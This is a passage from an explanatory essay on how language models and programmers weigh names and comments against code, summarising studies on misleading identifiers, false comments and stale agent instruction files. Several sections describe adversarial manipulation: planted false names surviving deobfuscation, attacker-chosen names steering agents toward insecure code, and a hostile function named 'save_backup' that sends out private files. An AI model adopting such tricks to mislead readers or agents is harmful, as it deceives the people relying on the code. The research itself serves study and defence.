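trace if (chance of error) × (cost of an error) > (cost of tracing)
```

Strictly, the first term should be the amount by which tracing *reduces* the chance of error, since a careful reader can still make mistakes. For a short function, the difference is small.

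Suppose tracing `find_max` takes two minutes, and the reader has seen only the name, which has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. In the first case, a programmer comes across `find_max` while looking for the part of a program that calculates tax. Misunderstanding it would waste about five minutes, so trusting the name wastes about 15 seconds on average. Tracing would take longer than that, so the programmer should trust the name and move on.

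In the second case, the programmer wants to use the function to cap refunds. If the function returns a sum, the cap will be far too high, and fixing the mistake will take a working day of 480 minutes. The expected loss is now 24 minutes, well above the two minutes that tracing takes. With these figures, tracing is worthwhile whenever a mistake would take more than 40 minutes to fix.

A reader has more reason to trace the code when a skim raises doubts. One who notices the addition but still answers "maximum" has about a 34 per cent chance of being wrong, so tracing is worthwhile if a mistake would waste at least about six minutes. The programmer looking for the tax calculation can still just about justify moving on.

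Tracing often takes much more work than this. *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (Das, Aman and colleagues, 2026) found that 89 per cent of the function calls in its Python study led to definitions in other files, frequently in third-party libraries. To trace such a call, the reader must find the other file, and the function there may call further functions. Programmers who rely on names for most of these calls are using their time well. A language model that traces step by step also uses more computation and keeps its user waiting longer.

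### Where the defence stops

This argument justifies using a name to avoid work, but not to overrule work the reader has already done. Suppose a reader writes out the values 0, 1, 3 and 6, and then answers that `find_max([1, 2, 3])` returns 3. Relying on the name saved no effort, because the reader had already traced the code, and the evidence favours 6 by about 53 to 1.

Names play a similar role in Brooks's theory of program understanding, as Arnaoudova and colleagues describe it. The reader starts with a vague hypothesis about the program and refines it using names and comments, sometimes checking it against the code in detail. Names are a good source of hypotheses because they are quick to read and usually right. But checking a hypothesis is useful only if the reader is willing to drop it when the code contradicts it.

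Very reliable names seem to be an exception. If names like `find_max` were accurate 99.9 per cent of the time, the name alone would give odds of 999 to 1 against "sum". A trace that favoured "sum" by 1,000 to 1 would then leave the two answers almost level, and a rational reader would have to take seriously that the trace might contain a slip. The reader should then trace the code again rather than discard the first result. If the second attempt is as reliable as the first and its slips are independent, another result of 6 raises the odds for "sum" to about 1,000 to 1.

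The strength of the case for relying on names also depends on the task. When someone asks for the exact output of a short, self-contained function, accuracy is the whole point, and a reader who answers from the name saves almost no work, since tracing `find_max` on three numbers requires three additions. The case is much stronger for a call to a function in another file, or for a quick summary of a long program.

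All the figures so far describe programmers who were trying to help their readers, or at least weren't trying to mislead them. When Arnaoudova and colleagues asked developers how mismatches in code they knew had come about, the most common explanation, given eight times, was that the code had changed after someone named it. Seven answers attributed the mismatch to a design choice or personal preference, five to a lack of thought, and two to reusing code without adapting the names. Nobody mentioned deceit, but the questionnaire did not list it as an option and few people would volunteer it.

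Deceptive authors lower the odds that a name is apt. Suppose that 10 per cent of the functions called `find_max` in some collection come from hostile authors, who always use the name falsely, and the rest come from ordinary programmers, who use it aptly 95 per cent of the time. The name is then apt in 85.5 per cent of cases, and the odds for "maximum" drop from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1. If hostile authors wrote half of the functions, the odds would be 0.9 to 1, slightly worse than a coin toss. A reader who knew this would learn almost nothing from the name. A reader who still assumed 19 to 1 would be better off with `func0`, because the name `find_max` would often mislead them.

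Averages like these understate the danger when an author is hostile. Honest programmers leave outdated names wherever they forget to update them, often where they do no harm, but a hostile author will put a false name where a mistake does the most damage, for example by naming a function `save_backup` when it sends private files to a stranger. This raises both the chance of error and the harm it does, so under the effort rule a reviewer should trace code from unknown contributors even when it is long and tedious. An experimenter who names a summing function `find_max` isn't hostile, but also breaks the usual link between name and body. A reader who hasn't been warned will start from the ordinary odds and has to trace the code to find out that they don't apply.

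## What comments add, and what to do when they contradict the code

A comment can be as long as the programmer likes, so it can give a reason, a warning or an exact description of the result, none of which fits in a function name like `find_max`. A comment can also be false without affecting how the program runs, because the computer doesn't execute comments.

### Four kinds of comment

This function works out how many cents to charge a customer's card. It contains a comment of each kind.

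```python
def amount_to_charge(prices):
    """Return the total in cents, but never less than 50."""
    # Add up the prices.
    total = sum(prices)
    # Add the 3% card fee.
    # The card company rejects smaller payments.
    return max(total, 50)
```

The comment "Add up the prices" repeats the line of code below it, so readers would lose nothing if it were deleted. Louis and Barr (2018), in *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments*, say that code entails a comment if a developer can verify the comment from the code alone. Such comments can still be useful. A short summary above a long function may contain nothing that the code doesn't show, but it saves the reader from working through the whole function. To find the useless ones, Louis and Barr trained a neural network to predict comments from code, on the principle that easily predicted comments add little.

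The code shows that there is a minimum charge, but only the comment about the card company explains why. Without the comment, a programmer might remove the minimum as pointless. Louis and Barr give a real example from Amazon's software kit for Android, a one-line method that returns the minimum size of the parts into which the software splits an upload. According to its comment, too low a value slows transfers down, which nobody could learn from the method itself.

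The docstring states a contract, meaning what callers can rely on. Without it, callers would not know that the amount is in cents. It is also a standard for judging the code, so if a programmer typed 500 instead of 50, nothing else in this function would reveal the mistake. A good contract can even substitute for the code. In an experiment in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), a language model that saw a function's first line and docstring, but not its body, could predict the function's outputs when the docstring was equivalent to the code.

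The comment "Add the 3% card fee" is stale because someone removed the line that added the fee and left the comment behind. Most readers would be better off without it, but if the fee was removed by accident, the comment may be the only trace of the fee. Comments that give reasons can also go stale when the card company changes its rules, and comments that state contracts can go stale when a programmer changes the minimum.

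### A docstring that contradicts its code

Python's `sorted` puts the smallest item first, so this function does the opposite of what its docstring describes.

```python
def rank(scores):
    """Return the list sorted in descending order."""
    return sorted(scores)

print(rank([2, 3, 1]))
```

The program prints [1, 2, 3]. Its output depends only on the code, not the docstring, so a reader who says it prints [3, 2, 1] is wrong.

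The code *should* probably print [3, 2, 1]. The code itself doesn't show what the programmer wanted, and the docstring is the best evidence available.

The bug could be in the body, which would then need `sorted(scores, reverse=True)`, or in the docstring, which would then need the word "ascending". As with `is_even`, the callers may show which. If another part of the program announces the first person on the list as the winner, the body is probably wrong, whereas the docstring is probably wrong if it announces the last.

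When a comment contradicts the code, past cases don't help much in deciding which is wrong. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Tan and colleagues searched Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache for such contradictions. They looked only at comments about locks and function calls, and found 60 contradictions. The code was wrong in 33 of them and the comment in 27.

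A docstring is evidence of what the programmer wanted only if it has some source other than the function's body. If a tool had written the docstring for `rank` by reading the code, it would have written "ascending", which would have removed the contradiction but not any bug. Consistent with this, *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments can help models repair faulty code, but that comments generated from the faulty code did not help and could mislead the models.

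### How often comments and code disagree

Nobody seems to have a good figure for the share of all comments that are false. The available studies measure related things.

Radmanesh and colleagues cite a study by Fluri and colleagues of three open-source systems, where 97 per cent of comment changes came in the same revision as the code change. That figure covers only the comments that programmers did update. *Are your comments outdated?* (2024) cites a study of more than 33,000 Java methods in projects that work with databases, where 77 per cent of the methods had no header comment and programmers rarely updated existing comments when they changed the code. Together, these findings suggest that programmers update a comment straight away or not at all. But many of the neglected comments will still be true, because code changes often don't affect what the comment describes.

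More recently, Treude and Baltes studied instruction files, which developers write to tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. They found potentially outdated references to code in 23.0 per cent of 356 projects, according to *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026). A project counts if it has even one such reference, so the share of false lines must be much lower.

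Mismatches also tend to come shortly before bugs. Radmanesh and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to look for outdated comments in the history of Apache projects. Changes that left a comment inconsistent with the code were about 1.5 times more likely to lead to a change that introduced a bug, and the link was strongest just after the mismatch appeared. Outdated comments may have misled programmers, but a programmer in a hurry is also likely both to leave the comment outdated and to make mistakes in the code. The study can't separate these explanations.

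### Reading with and without comments

Radmanesh and colleagues summarise a controlled experiment by Woodfield and colleagues in which programmers read programs that differed in how the code was divided into modules and in whether it had comments. Comments significantly improved comprehension. This supports the usual advice to write comments, but comparing code with and without comments doesn't show what happens when the comments are false.

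*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) separates the effect of a comment's content from the effect of its form, for language models that *write* code. The experimenters took comments that a stronger model had written for a programming problem and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer. Correct comments improved the weaker model's performance, but wrong comments of the same form did not. However, the wrong comments came mostly from harder problems and may also have been more tentative or confused in style.

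### Models that read false comments

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how false comments affect models that *read* code. It used 1,279 output-prediction questions, 800 about short functions written by a language model and 479 about solutions that people had submitted to a programming site. The researchers removed all existing comments, then added three kinds of false text and checked that the altered code still ran correctly.

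One of the test functions takes a string of zeros and ones and returns 2 for the input "0011". In the first version, false comments appear beside the function's main steps. One reads, "This function maps any input directly to zero as part of its design." In the second, similar sentences appear in print statements. These change the program's behaviour by printing extra text, but the returned value stays the same. In the third, a single comment gives a plausible but wrong answer: "The return value is 3."

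Seventeen models answered the questions, first immediately and then after working step by step. The table shows the average drop in accuracy. The last two columns give this drop as a share of the models' scores on the clean code.

| False text added | Fall when answering at once | Relative fall, at once | Relative fall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments about parts of the code | 13.5 points | 24% | 15% |
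| Similar text in print statements | 13.3 points | 24% | 20% |
| A comment giving a wrong answer | 11.1 points | 20% | 6% |

These questions have definite answers, so the fact that comments are usually true doesn't excuse the mistakes. The best excuse, and a good one for some models, is that a model answering at once has no room to trace the code. False comments lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 per cent in relative terms when it answered at once, but by only 5 per cent when it worked step by step. Smaller models often showed no such improvement. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell by 37 per cent when it answered at once and still fell by 35 per cent when it worked step by step.

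The published abstract of *CodeCrash* reports an average fall of 23.2 per cent. Half the weight of that average comes from a test that combines renaming, rewritten conditions and useless extra code, so the figure does not measure the effect of false comments alone.

Higher scores can also be misleading. When Lam and colleagues gave the models an output and asked for an input that would produce it, false comments raised the average score by about 4 per cent. This task can have several correct answers, and the comments seem to have led models to skip parts of the code and choose an easy one.

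The researchers also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering. These scored above 90 per cent on the clean code, and false comments mostly lowered their scores by 3 to 6 points, although o3-mini at low effort lost 12 on the human-written programs. The single wrong answer lowered o3-mini's score far more. At high effort, its score on the human-written programs fell from 100 per cent to about 72 per cent. At low effort it fell by 20 points, so extra reasoning did not protect the model. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point to the wrong answer.

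In four cases, the third model, QwQ-32B, wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In the case Lam and colleagues examined in detail, it first worked out the correct answer, then noticed the false comment, repeatedly doubted its own work and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times. Tracing the code repeatedly and getting the same result should have made it more confident that the comment was false, but it became less confident.

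### Newer models and the question of where the fault lies

*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on a task closer to the third question about `rank`. It used 456 documented Java methods from 25 real systems, with faults planted in the documentation, the code or both. The models had to report any contradiction and rank the sources by reliability. They were instructed not to favour documentation or code by default, since either can be wrong.

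The models detected 67 to 94 per cent of the faults in the documentation, but they also reported contradictions in 6 to 39 per cent of the methods that the researchers had not altered. The models' detection rates exceeded their false-alarm rates by 55 to 77 percentage points for faulty documentation, but by only 14 to 43 points for faulty code.

A reader who carefully compared the code with its documentation should notice a contradiction whichever one had changed. The models seem to have checked the documentation more closely than the code. Part of the gap may arise because a false sentence can be obvious, while a changed condition may matter only for a few inputs. The researchers balanced the faults by severity and had two people check them, but one set may still have been harder to spot.

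No model reliably ranked faulty code as less trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a contradiction but named only the documentation as affected, which counted as a miss on the main measure. With `rank`, this would mean noticing that the docstring and the body disagree and assuming the docstring is stale.

Some newer models were much better at noticing subtle contradictions. GPT-4o, which *CodeCrash* also tested, caught 76 per cent of the blatant ones and 32 per cent of the subtle ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96 and 86 per cent, although it also raised the most false alarms.

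### Is a false comment worse than a false name?

A programmer who names a function `find_max` hints at what it returns, while one who writes the comment "returns the largest value" asserts it. Readers therefore have more reason to believe the comment when the code leaves a question open, and they are less to blame if the comment is false. A false comment can also do more damage than a false name because it can be more specific. It can give the result for a particular input, which few function names do, and it can more easily lead a reader to skip the next few lines of code.

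Comments can contain instructions, such as "keep this list in alphabetical order", and a model that has learned to do what its user asks might treat text in the user's files as part of the request. Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore the comments in code that contained false ones. If the models had been following the comments out of obedience, this instruction should have stopped them. It made almost no difference when the models answered at once, so obedience explains little of the effect in that case. On the human-written programs, GPT-4o scored 64.5 per cent without false comments, 45.7 per cent with them, and 45.9 per cent with them and the instruction to ignore them. The instruction helped more when the models worked step by step. It raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70 to 82 per cent, which was still 10 points below its score on clean code.

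A contradiction between text and code probably matters more for coding agents, which receive instruction files on how to work. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu, who built 40 Python projects whose instruction files demanded a different coding style from the one already in the code. Agents followed the instructions in 90.1 per cent of the scored choices. When Xu and Wu added a sentence telling the agents to give priority to the existing code, the agents tended to follow the code's style instead. The first result is hard to call a failure of understanding, since a project's owner may well want new code to follow a new style.

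An instruction that relies on a false fact is different. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three real, outdated instructions on 22 repair tasks with two models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, and agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests, but the way the agent had written the command made the computer report success.

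The agents recovered and fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would read the same false line. Sonnet took about two more steps per run with the outdated command than with the correct one, an increase of a third. Deleting the line didn't save those steps, because Sonnet then had to work out for itself how to run the tests.

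## How models answer when names are removed or made false

Python lets a programmer write `len, print = print, len`. After that line, `print` measures length and `len` displays text. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put swaps like this above 1,000 real functions. They gave each model the swap, the function's first line and its docstring, then compared the probabilities it assigned to two versions of the body, the original, which the swap had made wrong, and a corrected one. Every model always assigned the wrong version the higher probability, and in some families the larger models preferred it more strongly. The researchers also asked chat models to pick the correct version from the two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4 per cent of the time, and two early Claude models 10 to 18 per cent. The swap was in the code, so the models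 had all the information they needed. But hardly anyone writes programs like these, and the models are now more than three years old.

Ordinary renaming is harder to interpret. A model's score may fall because it has lost useful information or because the new names misled it. Any reader who makes sensible use of names will do worse without them, so a drop caused by lost information is weak evidence of a flaw. An error is more serious if a false name causes it when the code shows the right answer. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the same programs with neutral names, which only remove information, and with misleading names, which also suggest something false.

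### The same functions under four sets of names

Shen and colleagues made this comparison in a set of tests they call Face/Off. They presented each function with its original names, names of similar meaning, neutral names, and misleading names from an unrelated function. They paired the two functions' names by kind and order of appearance, so the first variable in the original function received the name of the first variable in the unrelated one.

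The researchers tested the models on four tasks: judging whether a description fits a function, finding the function that fits a description, summarising a function in a sentence, and completing a half-written function. The larger models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The researchers also trained several smaller models, such as CodeBERT, for particular tasks. None of these models is newer than 2024, so all are far behind the best models of late 2026.

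For the matching task, the researchers paired each of 600 functions from CodeSearchNet with its true description and, separately, with an unrelated one. A model that rejected every pair would score 50 per cent. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Names | True descriptions accepted | Unrelated descriptions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Similar | 69.3% | 100% | 84.7% |
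| Neutral | 59.5% | 100% | 79.7% |
| Misleading | 39.2% | 96.6% | 67.9% |

Neutral names lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and misleading names lowered it by another 12. Almost all of the drop came from models rejecting true descriptions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell from 90.5 per cent to 85.3 with neutral names and 73.1 with misleading ones, and Llama 3 fell from 94.0 to 87.6 and 70.6. Llama 3 also accepted 18 per cent of the unrelated descriptions with misleading names, but none with neutral names.

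The loss from neutral names is easy to defend, because descriptions often mention a purpose and code without its names may not show it, as with `tax_due`. The models can't have relied much on finding a function's exact name in its description, since only 2 of the 600 descriptions contained it. The names of outside functions also helped. When the researchers moved those names away from where the code uses them, all four models lost a further 2 to 4 points compared with a control that had a similar extra line.

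Smaller models that search for code also scored highest with original names and lowest with misleading ones. They convert functions and descriptions into lists of numbers and rank the functions by their similarity to a description. A score of 100 means the right function always comes first. GraphCodeBERT, which also receives information about how data moves between variables, scored 94.0 with original names, 79.8 with neutral names and 45.8 with misleading ones.

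### Choosing between two descriptions

A model in the matching task can reject a true description just because it isn't sure. To test whether false names steer the answers, Shen and colleagues showed the model each function with two descriptions, its own and that of the function the misleading names came from. The model had to choose one, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

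| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |

Neutral names barely lowered the scores of the three stronger models here, although they had lowered the same models' scores by 5 to 9 points in the matching task. This is probably because choosing between two descriptions takes less evidence than judging one alone. Suppose `func0` adds up a list of numbers, and its description is "Works out the total of an invoice". A careful reader might reject this because nothing in the code mentions an invoice. But if the only alternative is "Converts a date into text", the same reader will choose the invoice description.

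GPT-4o-mini chose the correct description 99 times in 100 without the code's original names. With misleading names, it chose wrongly 24 times in 100, although the operations and the two descriptions were the same. The false names themselves caused the drop, not the loss of the original ones, because removing those had not lowered accuracy.

It is less clear how the false names led to wrong answers. They may have pulled models toward the answers they suggested. But with only two options, a model that was merely confused and guessing would also pick the false description half the time. For confusion alone to produce 24 per cent wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini would have had to guess on nearly half the functions.

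Open-ended tasks give better evidence that misleading names influence models' answers. When models summarised a function with misleading names taken from another function, their summaries were closer to the other function's description than to a random one. The summaries were even closer to the true description, so the names had only a partial influence.

Shen and colleagues also give an example from the completion task, in which GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that began like this:

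```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The original function calculates the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers from their mean. The model completed it correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. With the misleading names, it wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. This code overwrites the average that the existing line calculated.

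On this task, misleading names lowered scores by 11 to 29 points. Neutral names did much less harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 3 points higher with them.

However, completion is weaker evidence of a flaw than the choice between descriptions, because a half-written function leaves open what the programmer wants. In another version of the example, the researchers swapped two of the original names, so that a function named `mean` stored the average in a variable named `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned that variable, and the tests counted this as a failure, even though the function's name suggested that it should return the average.

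GPT-4o-mini chose the false description over the true one in one case in four, which seems too often for a rational reader. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that names are right 95 per cent of the time. A misleading name then gives odds of 19 to 1 for the false description. If a reading of the code is right 99 per cent of the time, it gives odds of 99 to 1 for the true description. Together, these odds favour the true description by about 5 to 1. They are averages, and some functions are harder to read than others, so a rational reader would still choose wrongly occasionally.

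A defender could reply that 19 to 1 is too low when all the variable names in a function suggest the same purpose, because in ordinary software such names are almost always accurate. That is a fair point about a first impression, but a reader who notices that the names conflict with the code should read the code again.

### When the code settles a variable's type

Shen and colleagues also tested the model on the 317 variables whose types follow from the nearby code, where names should hardly matter. The model had to choose one of 15 types for each variable. The researchers changed only that variable's name, to either a placeholder or a real name that suggests a different type, such as `count` for a list.

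| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the differences from the original name was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with misleading names than with neutral ones, by 5.4 points. These results count against the broad claim that models rely on names and ignore code. The models mostly used the nearby code when a few lines of it determined the answer.

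But this test was easier than the choice between descriptions. It had one false name among many true ones, whereas the other test replaced all the local names with names that belonged together. Most of the variables also had simple types, such as numbers or text, on which the models were often nearly perfect.

The test also never changed a function's name, the kind of name that seems to matter most. Shen and colleagues separately replaced one name at a time and scored the resulting summaries by their overlap with a reference. The average score was 16.8 after they replaced the function's name, 18.5 after a parameter's and 19.0 after a local variable's. The function's name probably matters more because it describes the whole function, while a variable's name describes only a part. Repetition doesn't explain the effect, since a function's name usually appeared only once in the code.

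### Summaries of classes and contest solutions

Le and colleagues, whose Minesweeper example showed a model missing a program's purpose, also measured the effect across two collections of code. ClassEval contains Python classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long, while LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests, where names typically have two characters. GPT-4o graded each summary on whether it captured the intent, covered the behaviour, explained the algorithm, stayed faithful to the code and was clear. The researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

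| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, names replaced | Contest code, original names | Contest code, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, lost 29 points on the classes but only 3 on the contest code. The other three models, from 2025, lost 11 to 20 points on the classes, and their results on the contest code ranged from a loss of 6 points to a slight gain. The four models scored almost the same on the classes with the original names but were 18 points apart without them, so a test on well-named code would not have shown the large differences in how much they could recover from the code alone.

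The contrast between the two collections has at least two causes. Replacing `n` with `var1` in a contest solution removes almost no information. The purpose of a contest solution is also closer to its behaviour than the purpose of a game or a cache is, so a reader can recover more of that purpose from the code alone.

These results therefore fit the view that models do worse because they lose information they were right to use. They don't show how much of the drop came from losing helpful names and how much from being misled by the replacements, because Le and colleagues pooled the results across their ways of replacing names. GPT-4o also judged the summaries, including its own, which makes its exact score less certain, but its score still fell the most in the table, despite any bias towards its own summaries.

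Summaries are even harder to score automatically. Shen and colleagues measured their word overlap with a human reference. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 with original names, 14.4 with neutral names and 13.7 with misleading ones. They also put all the tokens of each function in random order, which destroys the program, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarise the result. It scored 15.0, the same as for intact code with neutral names, compared with 18.8 for intact code with its original names. A summary can evidently get much of this score by using words on the right topic, so a small fall in word overlap is weak evidence about whether a model has understood what a function does.

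### True names that mislead

Ordinary names can also mislead a model, not just the misleading names that experimenters chose for these tests. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 to find seven well-known algorithms, including bubble sort and binary search, in open-source Java code. The models rated how likely each method was to implement a given algorithm, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers then replaced the identifiers with random names and repeated the test.

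The table shows recall, the share of real implementations that a model found, and precision, the share of its finds that were real.

| Model | Recall, original names | Recall, random names | Precision, original names | Precision, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 88% | 60% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 84% | 67% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 90% | 85% | 59% | 76% |

Recall fell by 4 points for GPT-4o mini and 5 points for Mixtral. The study's text reports a fall of this size for all three models, but its detailed results show a rise for Llama. Every model improved in precision and in F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The F1 gains ranged from 3 to 10 points.

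Neumüller and colleagues suggest that generic or misleading names caused false alarms. For example, `sort` is an accurate name for a method that doesn't use bubble sort, but a model would be wrong to treat the name as strong evidence of bubble sort.

This is some of the better evidence that models give names too much weight. An ideal reader would never do worse on average with the names than without them, because it could ignore them. These models did better overall without the names, even though the researchers had chosen the rating cut-off that gave the best F1 score with the original names.

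The dataset may exaggerate the effect because its makers used text searches to find candidates for each algorithm, which probably brought in a lot of code that resembled the algorithm but didn't implement it. Some apparent false alarms may also be real implementations that nobody had labelled. But missing labels should affect the results with and without names similarly, so they probably don't explain the improvement.

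### A false name beside a correct comment

A model can work out what code does and still pass on a false name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn scrambled JavaScript back into readable code. One program simulates a network whose points push each other apart. Before scrambling it, Guzmán Lorenzo renamed the repulsion setting to `attraction` and renamed the damping setting, which slows the points down, to `amplification`. The scrambled program still contained these names in encoded form, so the model could recover them.

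The model kept false names in the rewritten code in all eight standard runs on this program and all five on a second, route-finding program. In 15 of the 17 runs on the first program where false names survived, the model also described the operation correctly. For example, it wrote a comment about repulsion strength next to a setting named `attraction`.

Keeping the false name is defensible if the task is to recover what the programmer wrote, because the encoded names are the best record of that. Other results suggest that the model treated the task this way. It also kept `combustion` as the name for repulsion, which suggests that it was copying names whether or not they were plausible. When the prompt asked for a version written from scratch, the model kept `attraction` in only one of five runs and `amplification` in none. On readable code, it had corrected such names without being told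 to.

The model's behavior was harder to defend when the prompt asked it to check the names. With three such prompts, including one that warned that someone might have planted false names, the model took longer to answer but kept the names in all nine runs. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the model did replace false names when all of them came from engineering.

The study covers only two programs, and the person who designed them also judged the comments while knowing which names were false. But it shows that a model can write a wrong name without having misread the code. The wrong name can still do harm, because the next reader has only the clean-looking code. In a three-run pilot, new sessions of the same model noticed the wrong names twice but never fully corrected them.

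### Tests on newer models

No study yet seems to have fully compared how the strongest models of late 2026 handle code with original, neutral and misleading names. The closest studies mix renaming with other changes or use smaller models.

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested agents that look for security flaws by constructing an input that crashes a program. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3 per cent of attempts on the original code. Its success rate fell to 49.7 per cent after fixed rewrites, which include renaming variables, changing the form of loops and adding code that never runs. It fell to 36.8 per cent after the kinds of reorganisation programmers do in normal work, such as moving repeated lines into a helper function. The reorganisation did not include simple renaming.

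A frontier model of 2026 was still sensitive to how code is written, but the study doesn't show how much of this is due to names. The larger fall without renaming suggests that names are only part of a wider problem. The researchers also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve in their original form, which gives the original versions some advantage.

Other results are more favourable to the models. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models translate short functions from four programming languages into Python, then ran the translations. The researchers disguised the functions in five ways, two of which replaced the names with meaningless ones. On average across the disguises, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 92.9 to 90.0 per cent, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3 to 90.5. Of the five weaker models, four lost 2 to 12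 points and one gained 13.

Translation should be robust in this way, because a model can translate each operation without knowing what the program is for. But the average may understate the effect of renaming, since one of the other disguises only removes formatting. Wen and colleagues also did not test misleading names.

Models still did worse with misleading names in tests that included them. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) report that neutral names barely lowered two small reasoning models' scores on output prediction, while misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12 points. Two other models already scored too low to drop much. *NameTrap* (2026) reports that coding agents running on a recent open model wrote insecure code more often when an attacker had chosen the names than when the names were neutral or random.

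### What models represent apart from the name

A misled model may have failed to work out what the code does, or it may have worked it out and then given the name too much weight. Its answers alone can't show which happened, so some researchers have looked at its activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In the first, the names and comments agree with the code. In the second, a small change in wording, such as "odd" for "even", makes them contradict it. In the third, the researchers kept the original words and changed the code instead. They tested four older open models, all small by current standards (7 to 8 billion parameters).

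The contradictions lowered accuracy in output prediction by 40 points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched what the false words suggested. When the models wrote tests for the functions, 18 to 42 per cent of the expected results followed the false words. These effects are inflated because the researchers kept only examples that had misled at least one of the models. They also didn't separate the effects of names and comments.

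Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching to find where the false word has its effect. They ran a model on two versions of a function, copied the activations for one token at one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second run's answer shifted toward the first's. If the answer shifts most of the way, those activations carry information that affects it.

In the early layers, the changed word had the strongest effect. In the middle layers, a few other tokens, often just one, also carried some of the effect. In one function that tests whether a number is even, that token was the 0 that the code compares with the remainder. In the late layers, the effect was concentrated at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

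So a false word can alter how the network represents part of the code before it answers. This resembles the reader who sees `find_max` and then mistakes an addition for a comparison, using the name twice. Patching shows where the word's influence passes through the network, but it doesn't establish that the model misread the 0.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied whether models represent what a variable does separately from its name. They used eleven roles defined by Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied how programmers use variables. A "gatherer" accumulates values, as `total` does in `sum_list`. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, as `largest` would in a function that really found the maximum.

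The researchers trained a probe for each role in five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a property from a model's activations. Given one variable with the role and one without it, the probes ranked the right one higher about 91 per cent of the time. Replacing both variables' names with neutral ones lowered this score by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, while the score of a classifier given only the names fell from 60 per cent to 49, no better than guessing. The activations therefore contain information about a variable's role that doesn't come from its name.

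Some of that information may come from other superficial features, since the surrounding names and comments stayed in place. When the researchers edited the code so that a variable lost its role, the probes usually scored the edited version lower than the original. But the probes' yes-or-no classifications still assigned the variable that role in about 70 per cent of the edited cases.

It is also unclear whether the models use this information. Vasson and colleagues altered a model's activations while it wrote code, to add or remove a variable role. This often changed the variables' roles, but it usually broke the program. Among programs that still passed their tests, the targeted changes had no clear advantage over random ones.

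These findings weaken the explanation that false names mislead models because models have no representation of what variables do apart from their names. The problem may instead be how models weigh that information against a false name. But Vasson and colleagues used only neutral names, so they did not test whether a model still represents a running total as a gatherer when the variable is named `largest`.

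## Whether a lower score after renaming shows reliance on names

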